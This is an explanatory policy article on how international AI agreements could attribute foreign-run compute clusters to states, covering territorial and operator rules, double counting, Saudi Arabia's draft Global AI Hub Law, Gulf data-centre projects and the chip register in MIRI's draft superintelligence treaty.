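# Counting foreign-run AI clusters once: territorial and operator attribution in international AI agreements

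## How computing power is counted, and how one cluster can belong to two states or none

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. An international agreement on AI could cap each state's compute or require states to register it. Either way, the agreement needs a rule for deciding which state each data centre belongs to. The answer is clear when a domestic company runs the data centre, but less clear for an enclave cluster, which is a group of AI chips located in one state (the host state) but run by the government or a company of another (the home state), sometimes under the home state's own law. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law for such sites.

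If both states include the enclave in their totals, anyone who adds up the totals or compares them with limits counts the same chips twice, which is usually called double counting. If each state leaves the enclave for the other to count, its chips become uncounted compute, meaning that they fall within the scope of the agreement but appear in no state's total.

### Why an agreement would count chips

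*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its hardware. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep people from getting them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Training a leading model often takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. A few firms dominate the key steps in making the chips, and computing capacity is easy to measure and report. The paper discusses several measures, including an international registry of AI chips.

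*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of runs above 10²². To check compliance, member states would locate existing chips, track new ones and allow no large cluster outside a monitored facility. These limits apply to training runs and unmonitored clusters. A different treaty could cap the computing power each state may hold or host, and whether a state was in breach would then depend on which chips were counted as its own.

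No such agreement is in force. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow development of the most advanced models, and the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026).

### Operations and operations per second

The size of a training run and the capacity of a cluster have similar-looking units. A training run has a total: the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that the chips perform from start to finish. A cluster has a rate, in operations per second (FLOP/s). It has that capacity even when it stands idle, and a small cluster can match a large one if it runs for long enough. The link between them is time:

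duration = total operations ÷ (capacity × share of capacity in actual use)

Treaty drafters and analysts usually state capacity in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a widely used AI chip from the US company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Their draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. At half their peak speed, a cluster of that size would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need under six hours. Scher and colleagues reason that a cap on unmonitored capacity makes an illegally large run too slow to be practical, which is why a limit on training leads to a register of chips.

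The number of H100-equivalents a chip counts as can depend on the number format used to measure its speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares chips by their speed in 8-bit formats. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100 itself performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed, and counts as one unit in either format. The two methods give different results for chips whose 8-bit speed is not twice their 16-bit speed. A chip that performed 989 trillion operations per second in both formats would count as one H100-equivalent by its 16-bit speed and half of one by its 8-bit speed. A state with 100,000 such chips could therefore report either 100,000 or 50,000 H100-equivalents,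 so a treaty that set ceilings would have to specify the number format before addressing ownership.

### One stock of chips, several national shares

A country's share of the world's compute depends on whether one counts chips by location or by owner. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity for 2024, of which 9.2 gigawatts, or 67 percent, were located in the United States. Counting by owner, Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were located. The difference between these percentages does not measure how much compute US companies run abroad, because the first covers electrical power in 2024 and the second covers chips a year later.

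In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and recorded who operated each one. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value, which the paper used as a proxy for computing capacity. An earlier industry estimate put 54 percent of world capacity on US soil. By adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, the paper estimated that the US government could claim some legal authority over 76 percent of world compute.

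That figure combines claims on two grounds, location and operator. If the other states also claimed everything on their own soil, which is 46 percent, the shares would add up to 122 percent. The extra 22 points would be US-run data centres abroad, counted twice.

The estimate is rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment value. Excluding that part raises the US share of foreign value from 48 to about 75 percent and the worldwide figure to more than 88 percent. Filling in the missing data on Chinese projects would lower both shares. Still, under any of these assumptions, the choice of counting rule would move a large part of the world's compute from one national total to another.

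### The grounds for a claim

International law supports attributing a cluster to a state by either territory or operator. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, traces a state's authority to two features of statehood, a territory and a population. In principle, a state has jurisdiction over all persons, property and activities on its territory, and over its nationals wherever they are. A territorial rule assigns a cluster to the host state. An operator rule assigns it to the home state, based on the operator's nationality or on who controls the cluster.

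*Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) covers activities that risk physical harm across a border. In these articles, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, treats location on a state's territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction and gives the territorial state's jurisdiction priority over competing ones. The Commission allowed for cases in which a state must yield jurisdiction on its own territory. Its main example is a foreign ship in innocent passage through coastal waters, where the duties fall on the flag state. Oxman adds leased land, over which another state may exercise something close to territorial jurisdiction if the lease provides for it. A data embassy, a data centre in one state that both states agree to place under the other's law, could plausibly raise the same question. So even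 a territorial rule would need a sentence on leases and special zones.

A company's nationality is harder to determine than a building's location. Many common-law countries look to the state of incorporation, many civil-law countries to the company's seat, and for some purposes states look to whoever holds the controlling interest. A cloud company registered in one country, with its head office in a second and its main owner in a third, has three possible home states. In the Barcelona Traction case, the International Court of Justice did not let Belgium bring a claim on behalf of a company incorporated in Canada, although most of the shareholders were Belgian. By contrast, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US export-control agency, ties a licence requirement for advanced chips to the headquarters of the recipient or of its ultimate parent company. If an operator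 rule did not specify which test applies, each state would have to choose its own.

Control is a separate ground, and the word has a special legal sense. The International Law Commission uses it to cover a state that exercises authority in fact without any legal right to it, as an occupying power may, so that the state is still held to its duties. For a data centre, control would more naturally mean the practical power to decide which jobs the chips run, who may log in and whether the machines stay on. Nationality and control in this sense can attach to different states, for instance where a home-state company maintains the machines and a host-state ministry decides what runs on them.

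A fourth option is to attribute a cluster by its customer's nationality. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Users matter because the firms that build the most advanced models often own few chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly all of which belonged to its cloud providers.

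It can be hard to assign chips to their users, however. Epoch AI excludes the chips that Google rents to Anthropic from its figure for Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory, because DeepMind cannot use them. It has no equally clear answer for the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, which could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. A treaty that counted chips by customer would face the same problem, and would also have to account for data centres that serve customers from many countries at once and replace them at short notice.

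### A claim is not control, and claims may overlap

A state with a sound legal claim to a cluster may still have little practical control over it. Richardson and colleagues note that a government's ability to obtain data, restrict the use of the chips or enforce its rules depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The home state can give orders to the company's head office, but Oxman notes that enforcement on foreign territory raises the question of the other state's consent. The host state can send officials to the building, but they may not be able to tell what the chips are computing. The state that counts the chips in its total under a treaty may therefore not be the one best placed to inspect them or shut them down.

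The law of jurisdiction also does not generally require that only one state hold a claim. Several states may have authority over the same matter, and for hazardous activities the International Law Commission says that each of them must comply with the rules, jointly where appropriate. This works for duties, because two governments can both supervise a cluster with some wasted effort, but if both include it in their totals, the sum is wrong. Ships are an exception. Each takes the nationality of the state that registers it, and a ship that sails the high seas under two flags counts as having no nationality. No comparable international rule assigns each data centre to a single state.

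### A worked example

A hypothetical host state has 200,000 H100-equivalents on its soil. Its own companies run 100,000 of them, and the home state runs the other 100,000 as an enclave cluster. The home state also runs all 1,000,000 H100-equivalents on its own soil. The two territories together contain 1,200,000. The enclave would be less than one percent of the world's cumulative total, which had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared.

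Each state now makes a declaration, a formal report of what it holds or hosts. The treaty also sets ceilings of 150,000 for the host state and 1,050,000 for the home state.

| How the states count | Host state | Home state | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the territorial rule | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Both use the operator rule | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Both claim the enclave | 200,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,300,000 |
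| Both disclaim the enclave | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Ceiling | 150,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,200,000 |

If both states use the same rule, the total is correct whichever rule they use. The choice affects only which state exceeds its ceiling. Under the territorial rule, the host state is 50,000 over its ceiling and the home state has room to spare. Under the operator rule, the positions are reversed. One state is in breach either way, even though the two ceilings together equal the physical total.

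If both states count the enclave, the host state by territory and the home state by operator, their combined total is 100,000 too high. Both states then exceed their ceilings.

If each state picks the rule that suits it, the host state counts by operator and declares 100,000 chips, while the home state counts by territory and declares 1,000,000. Both comply, because each has correctly applied a recognised rule, but neither declaration includes the 100,000 chips in the enclave. The home state could double the size of the enclave without changing either declaration.

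The sum of the declarations would reveal the gap only to someone who had an independent figure for the physical total. Even a correct sum is weak evidence that each cluster was counted once, because with several enclaves, one that both states claim can offset another of the same size that neither claims. To find such errors, someone has to reconcile the two states' declarations by comparing them cluster by cluster and resolving the differences. The comparison will still miss a cluster that neither state has declared, unless the rules require at least one of them to list it.

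## Saudi Arabia's draft hub law and foreign-run data centres

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would let foreign governments and companies host data on Saudi soil under foreign law. The country's technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), opened a month-long public consultation on the draft on 14 April 2025. CST (2025) described three models. The "Private Center" is meant for foreign countries that want to host their data and services in the Kingdom, and the "Extended Center" and "Virtual Center" are meant for large AI and cloud companies that would serve customers worldwide from there. Lawyers who have written about the draft call all three "hubs".

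The law appears still to be a draft, so its terms may change. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described it as under review on 9 June 2026, and there has been no public sign since that the government has adopted it. Law firms' summaries of the text, published during the consultation, disagree on a few points that matter for counting.

The draft concerns data more than computing. Nick O'Connell, a technology lawyer in Saudi Arabia, points out in *KSA* (2025) that AI appears only in the title, while the text refers to "advanced technologies". A hub might hold only government archives on ordinary servers. Only a hub with AI chips would be an enclave cluster, and the draft's three categories do not separate hubs with AI chips from those without. *KSA* is also the fullest account of the regulator's powers.

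### The three types of hub

A hub can be a whole data centre or a physically isolated and clearly demarcated section of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). One building could therefore contain two foreign governments' hubs next to an ordinary Saudi server hall. A treaty register that listed only buildings would not show which state each group of chips belonged to.

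The Private Hub is the closest of the three to a data embassy. Estonia set up the first data embassy under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state records outside its territory. Two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law warn that the treaties on diplomatic and consular premises apply only to traditional missions. A data embassy's protection therefore has to come from an agreement between the two governments. A compute treaty that referred to "diplomatic premises" would not settle which state counts a data embassy, because the two states could disagree about whether the site qualified.

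Under the Saudi draft, a foreign government (the "guest country") would run a Private Hub for its own exclusive use and under its own law. It would first need a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft as offering immunities for the hub's staff, premises, communications, data and "technology stack", and as leaving the details to the bilateral agreement. This stack would presumably include the chips. Saudi authorities could enter in an emergency such as a fire, and the Kingdom would have to protect the site and supply the resources it needs.

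These immunities would make a territorial rule awkward to apply. Saudi Arabia would have to declare chips in a building that its inspectors could not normally enter. It would know roughly how much electricity the site drew, which limits how many chips could be running there, but it would not know which chips they were. An accurate figure would have to come from the guest country, or from inspections allowed under the two governments' agreement.

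An approved company runs an Extended Hub under agreements with both governments. Singh (2025) adds in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* that the company may be local or foreign. The guest country's law applies, and that country must ensure the operator complies. The summaries differ on whose data the hub would hold. O'Connell describes it as hosting data for the guest country, whereas Clyde & Co describe an operator hosting data for itself or its own subscribers. The regulator's announcement fits Clyde & Co's reading better, because it describes this model as intended for AI and cloud companies with customers worldwide.

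The privileges of an Extended Hub are also uncertain. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reports that the provisions on Private Hubs apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on privileges unclear, and Singh calls the privileges limited. The bilateral agreement would probably determine them, so two Extended Hubs in the same city could have different protection from Saudi inspectors. Outside the hub, the operator would remain under Saudi law unless the Kingdom specifically exempted it.

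A Virtual Hub would need no agreement between governments. A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia would run it with the regulator's approval and without diplomatic privileges. Foreign law would govern only "customer content", meaning the software, data, images and other material that customers store, transmit or process there. The provider could choose only the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, which the draft calls the "designated foreign state". That state's courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over the content and could order the provider to preserve it or hand it over. Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, but would keep a right to act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could harm the Kingdom or another state.

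The Saudi Council of Ministers could end an arrangement for any of the three hub types to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations with the other state lapsed. Al Tamimi & Company report that a Private or Extended Hub would then keep its privileges for the period set in the bilateral agreement, and that a Virtual Hub would have a transition period of, for example, 120 days. The Council could thus change the law that applies to a cluster without any chips moving. If a treaty counted clusters by governing law, that decision would also change two states' totals.

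A new Saudi authority would keep a register of all hubs, listing the foreign states and agreements linked to each. The register would be a good starting point for a treaty declaration, because it would already pair each site with the other state that might claim it. O'Connell does not mention chips or computing capacity among the register's contents, so a treaty would have to add them.

### Which state would claim each hub

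The table shows which state could claim the chips in each type of hub. It includes a third possible rule, under which a cluster belongs to the state whose law governs it.

| Hub type | Territorial rule | Operator rule | Governing-law rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Saudi Arabia | Guest country | Guest country |
| Extended | Saudi Arabia | The operating company's state, which may be the guest country, Saudi Arabia or a third state | Guest country |
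| Virtual | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia by place of incorporation; possibly another state by parent company | Designated foreign states for customers' content; Saudi Arabia for the rest |

Private Hubs are the simplest case because there are only two possible claimants, and they must negotiate an agreement before the hub can open. They could specify there, in one sentence, which of them declares the chips. An Extended Hub could have three claimants if a US company ran a hub in Saudi Arabia under German law. Germany would have a claim although it neither hosted the chips nor had a company running them.

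In a Virtual Hub, two states can each have grounds to claim the same machine. If a French company trains a model there, French law governs the training data and the finished model because they are customer content. Saudi law still governs the chips, the building, the power supply and the provider's licence to operate. France might therefore be the better state to enforce a treaty limit on training runs, which concerns what customers do with the chips, and Saudi Arabia the better one to enforce a ceiling on the number of chips.

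CST wants large AI and cloud companies to use this model, and many of them are foreign. The provider must be incorporated in Saudi Arabia, but a US cloud company could presumably qualify by setting up a Saudi subsidiary. An operator rule based on incorporation would then assign the hub to Saudi Arabia, while a rule based on the ultimate parent company would assign it to the United States.

Counting a Virtual Hub by governing law would raise the same problem as counting by customer, since one hub can serve several countries. If a hub with 30,000 H100-equivalents had French, Indian and Brazilian customers and each country declared all of it, their declarations would total 90,000. The countries could divide the capacity by hours of use, but no country would then count the idle chips. Governing law is therefore a poor basis for counting a Virtual Hub, though it is workable for a Private Hub,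 where a single foreign law covers the whole site.

### The rule for embassies and bases in national accounts

Statisticians have a rule for sites that are in one country but belong to another for some purposes. The System of National Accounts, the United Nations standard behind figures such as gross domestic product (GDP), assigns production to economic territories, which mostly follow state borders. The 2008 edition makes an exception for embassies, consulates, military bases and scientific stations, which it places in the economic territory of the government that uses them if the host government has formally agreed to their presence. The International Monetary Fund's 2009 balance of payments manual, which follows the same definitions, adds that operations on the site must be largely exempt from local laws. A foreign government's office that is fully subject to host-state law therefore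 belongs to the host economy.

The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a revised edition of the System of National Accounts in March 2025, which keeps the concept of economic territory. Its best-known changes concern what counts as an asset rather than which economy an embassy or military base belongs to. For example, it treats data as something that economies produce.

A Private Hub would probably meet this test. It has clear boundaries, a foreign government uses it, the host government has agreed to it in writing, and the draft offers immunities from local law. The main doubt is whether the bilateral agreement would exempt the hub from enough of Saudi law. A Virtual Hub would fail, because a Saudi company runs it commercially and has no immunities.

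Most Extended Hubs would probably not qualify for the exception either. It covers sites that governments use for purposes such as diplomacy, defence or science, and a cloud company serving its own subscribers is an ordinary business in the host economy. The case for an exception is stronger on O'Connell's reading, in which the hub holds the guest country's own data.

If a compute treaty used this rule, the guest country would count Private Hubs, and Saudi Arabia would count Virtual Hubs and most Extended Hubs. Each chip would be counted once, provided both governments classified the site the same way. Disagreements would matter more than they do in economic statistics. An embassy is such a small part of the host's economy that misclassifying it hardly changes GDP, but in the worked example, reclassifying the enclave cluster would be enough to bring the host state under its ceiling.

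National accounts also separate ownership from location. The output of a US company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia counts toward Saudi GDP, while the parent's share of the profit counts toward US gross national income. Both figures are correct, but a world total uses only one of the two measures. A compute register could likewise publish one total by location and another by operator, as long as the treaty specified which total the ceilings applied to.

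### How often location and operator differ

Foreign companies already run many data centres under ordinary host-state law, without anything like a hub agreement. Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 projects outside the United States is the broadest attempt to count them. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. They first asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each country, then used ordinary searches and industry databases where it returned nothing clear. They checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

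The resulting dataset covers $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The figures below show who operated the projects.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic companies elsewhere | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | Negligible |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the US share was even higher, at 27 percent of projects and 56 percent of value. Because US-run projects tend to be large, the number of data centres would be a misleading measure of how much compute shifts from one state's total to another's when the counting rule changes.

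Richardson and colleagues put the share of value under foreign operators at about 53 percent by adding the US and Chinese shares. This slightly overstates the foreign-run share, because the Chinese figure includes Chinese companies operating in China. Among projects with a known operator, the true figure is between 48 and 53 percent of the total value.

The missing operators matter more. The researchers knew the host country of all 775 projects but not the operator of 53 percent of them, so only a territorial rule could have been applied to every project. Some projects with no known operator were still being planned and may not have had one yet. A treaty could also require companies to disclose what they do not publish. Even so, an operator rule would need extra reporting before anyone could check a declaration, whereas satellite images or a site visit can confirm a building's location.

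The study has other weaknesses. Its opening question was about "sovereign" projects, which probably brought in more government-backed schemes than a neutral search would have. Some entries cover a single building, while others cover a campus of many buildings. Investment value is a rough measure of computing capacity, since land and labour cost more in some countries and large buyers get discounts on chips. The search also ended in the third quarter of 2024, so it missed the large Gulf projects that companies announced in 2025.

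*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguished three things people mean when they say a country has its own AI compute: the data centres are on its territory, its companies own them, or its companies supply the chips. The study covered nine public cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity on demand. They were from the United States, China and Europe and together held about 70 percent of the world market. The unit of analysis was the cloud region, a cluster of large data centres that a provider links and sells as one location.

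ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that a census found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. The 132 were spread over 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by domestic companies. In most of the 33 countries, then, a territorial rule would assign every region in the census to the host state, while an operator rule would assign it to a foreign state.

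The choice of providers partly explains this result. All nine came from the United States, China or Europe, so any region counted in Brazil or South Africa had to be foreign-run. The researchers acknowledged that smaller local providers might add meaningful capacity in their home markets. The census also left out clusters that companies build for their own use.

The number of cloud regions also doesn't show how many chips a country hosts. For an earlier census, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies. None of them would or could say how many chips each region had, which the companies treat as highly confidential. A host state that had to declare its total under a territorial rule would need this information from foreign companies, and might have to pass a law to get it.

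The two Oxford studies and the 775-project dataset all show that foreign operators are common outside the few countries with large cloud companies of their own. They do not establish how much AI compute is involved. The 775-project study's figure of 22 percent for the share of world capacity that US companies run abroad covers data centres in general, and AI compute may be more concentrated. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from a US think tank, 90 percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. If so, at most 10 percent is elsewhere, and US companies could run 22 percent of the world's AI compute abroad only if much of it were in China.

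Ten percent of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would still be 1.5 million, or 15 times the enclave cluster in the worked example. Epoch AI's ownership figures do not narrow the range much, because they combine chips at home and abroad.

### Two projects in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had little AI capacity in the public cloud when Lehdonvirta and colleagues took their census in October 2023. Saudi Arabia had two cloud regions, one of which offered Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. The Emirates had three regions, none of which offered the AI chips in the survey. Both countries have since attracted much larger projects with US companies.

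Amazon Web Services (AWS) plans to open its first Saudi cloud region in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). AWS and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, also plan to offer up to 50 megawatts of capacity in a new AI zone by 2028. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 50 megawatts would run about 36,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 50 megawatts of them would equal more than 36,000 H100s. MCIT (2026), the Saudi communications ministry, reported that its minister put the country's total data-centre capacity at more than 440 megawatts.

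A territorial rule would assign both the AWS region and the 50 megawatts to Saudi Arabia. An operator rule would assign the region to the United States if the treaty defined the operator as the parent company. The joint capacity is harder to attribute, because one partner might run the building and the other the cloud service. The treaty would have to specify which of these roles makes a company the operator. Otherwise, both companies' home states could claim the same chips.

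Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi, is much larger. Digital Watch's *Stargate UAE marks a bold $30bn leap in AI infrastructure* puts its expected cost at more than $30 billion and its area at 19.2 square kilometres, with a first phase due in the third quarter of 2026. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they planned a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 would build and the US companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate. A gigawatt would run about 700,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. A territorial rule would attribute all of these chips to the UAE, while an operator rule would attribute them to the United States. US export licensing for advanced chips already gives Washington some influence over the site.

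Gulf companies are also investing in the United States, where Humain and the US company Global AI plan to build large AI data centres, according to Intelligent CIO North America's *Global AI and HUMAIN partner to accelerate sovereign AI*. If an operator rule assigned chips to the home country of the operator's ultimate owner, Saudi Arabia could have to declare the chips Humain ran in the United States, while the United States declared those AWS ran in Saudi Arabia.

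## A draft treaty on superintelligence and its register of chip clusters

The bilateral agreement behind a Saudi hub could settle which state reports that hub's chips, but a compute treaty would need a general rule. The fullest published treaty text, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in November 2025, would make each member state register its larger chip clusters. It does not make clear which state registers an enclave cluster. Registering a cluster twice would do little harm, because the draft limits training runs and sets no national totals, but a cluster that no state registers could be dangerous.

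MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other states would join later. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations and coordinate inspections.

### Borders, jurisdiction and territory

Article II of the draft defines 20 terms but does not define "jurisdiction". The provisions that could apply to an enclave cluster use several wordings.

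| Provision | Wording | State responsible for an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Article I, ban on developing superintelligence | "within their borders and jurisdictions" | Probably both |
| Article IV, limits on training | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Home state for its own companies; arguably also the host state |
| Article V, monitored facilities | "within their jurisdiction" | Either |
| Article V, register | "their" clusters | Either |
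| Article X, access for inspectors | "the nation in which the site is present" | Host state |
| Article XV, removal of chips on withdrawal | "its territory" | Host state |

A host state could read Article V as covering the enclave because the site is on its territory. Richardson and colleagues note that governments commonly claim data centres on this basis. In an appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues also expect each country to locate the clusters "within its borders".

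The same host state could argue that Article V excludes the enclave. Article I lists borders and jurisdictions separately, which suggests the two terms mean different things, and Article V mentions only jurisdiction. If the host state has agreed that foreign law governs the site and that its own officials may not enter, as it might for a Saudi Private Hub, it could say the site is inside its borders but outside its jurisdiction.

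The home state has a similar choice. It could register the enclave because one of its own companies runs it, or leave it out because Article V refers to a "domestic" process of gathering chips into monitored facilities and the home state's police cannot search buildings in another country.

On balance the draft favours attributing foreign-run clusters to the host state, since its provisions on searches, inspections and withdrawal all apply by territory. But the appendix is an explanation rather than treaty text, so a government that wanted to keep an enclave off its register would have a reasonable argument.

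Richardson and colleagues point out that the territorial principle also extends to conduct abroad that has substantial effects on a state's territory. Scher and colleagues regard superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every country, so every member state could claim jurisdiction over every large training run on this ground. It therefore would not help assign a cluster to a single state.

The draft treaty's commentary on Article VIII, which restricts AI research, gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. It says all three states should be responsible for preventing prohibited research. Shared responsibility is riskier for a register than for a ban, because each state may assume that another has registered the cluster.

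Article IV applies to the organisation that trains a model rather than to the chips. If a home-state company trained a model in the enclave, the home state might therefore report the training run while the host state registered the cluster. The technical body could work with that division as long as it could link the two reports.

### What goes on the register

A cluster must go on the register if its capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same jobs over a network.

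This definition can produce a cluster with two home states. Two foreign governments might each keep ten H100s in separate hubs in one Saudi building. Neither hub would reach the threshold alone, but together they would form a cluster of 20. Ten chips in the host state and ten in the home state would also form one cluster if they shared work over a network. The draft has no rule for dividing such a cluster's entry between states.

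Each state would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find its clusters, move them into facilities it has declared to the technical body, and submit its first register. Existing large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned if they accepted monitoring. For each cluster, the state would list the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and how the chips are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

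The deadline looks optimistic for small clusters. In their own timetable for finding chips, Scher and colleagues expect states to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year.

The required entries do not include the owner or operator. The technical body could therefore add up the chips in each location, but it would need more information to count the chips US companies run worldwide. A treaty that counted clusters by operator would need the register to include at least the operator's name.

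A state would have to give 14 days' notice before chips moved, even within its own borders, and wait for the technical body's approval. For a shipment between countries, the sending and receiving states would coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. Inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified their destruction.

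These rules would catch some omissions. If a US company shipped 10,000 chips to an enclave in the Gulf after the treaty took effect, the technical body would have a record of their arrival and could ask why no register listed them. There would be no such record for chips that were already in the enclave.

The rules on transfers also seem to assume that chips physically move. If a US company sold its enclave to a French company, the chips would stay in the same racks, and it is unclear whether the sale would count as a transfer that needed notice. On a territorial reading this hardly matters, because the host state's entry stays the same. On an operator reading, the cluster would pass from the US register to the French one, and it could end up on neither if the United States deleted its entry and France did not add one.

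### Duplicates and omissions

Suppose that every chip in the worked example is an H100 with a serial number, and that the host state registers 200,000 chips and the home state 1,100,000. Both figures include the 100,000 in the enclave. The technical body can remove the duplicates by comparing the serial numbers:

distinct chips = host state's entries + home state's entries − entries on both registers

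That gives 200,000 + 1,100,000 − 100,000 = 1,200,000, which is the correct total. Until someone makes the comparison, the duplicate mainly causes some extra paperwork and perhaps a second request to monitor the same site, but it doesn't put any state over a limit. The draft lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production, but that cap applies to new chips and is not a national allowance.

If neither state registers the enclave, the two registers contain 1,100,000 different serial numbers and no sign that anything is missing. The technical body needs a third list to find the gap:

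missing chips = chips produced − chips certified as destroyed − distinct chips on all registers

Article VI would supply that list for new chips, because the technical body would track each chip from the factory until its installation in a declared cluster. The body would have to rely on incomplete sales records for older chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have traceable owners too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million could remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even a complete list would identify the missing chips but not their locations.

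Leaving a cluster off the register is dangerous under this draft because inspectors monitor only declared clusters for prohibited training runs. By Scher and colleagues' figures, an unmonitored cluster of just 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

Satellites would probably find the 100,000-chip enclave in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But satellites would be little use for a hub that occupied one section of a larger data centre.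 The building would already be known, and the question would be whether any state had declared the chips in that section.

A strict territorial rule would also miss clusters in states outside the treaty. If only the United States and China had joined, US-run clusters in the Gulf would appear on no register. The draft includes a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members, which would limit the number of new clusters like these. It does not expressly assign to any member's register the chips that the member's companies already run in a non-member state.

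### How national ceilings would change the problem

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) discusses agreements that would restrict the size, quantity and location of large computing facilities. A limit on the size of each facility works without attributing the facility to a state, but a limit on how much computing power each state may have requires attribution.

If both states counted the enclave, each would exceed its ceiling in the worked example by 50,000 chips. Matching serial numbers would show that the same 100,000 chips were on both registers, but not which state's ceiling they should count against. A state that leaves an enclave to the other's register avoids some inspections under MIRI's draft, and under a ceiling it could also buy 100,000 more chips for its own use. A treaty with ceilings would therefore need an attribution rule in its text, as the treaty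 on conventional forces in Europe did for tanks and aircraft.

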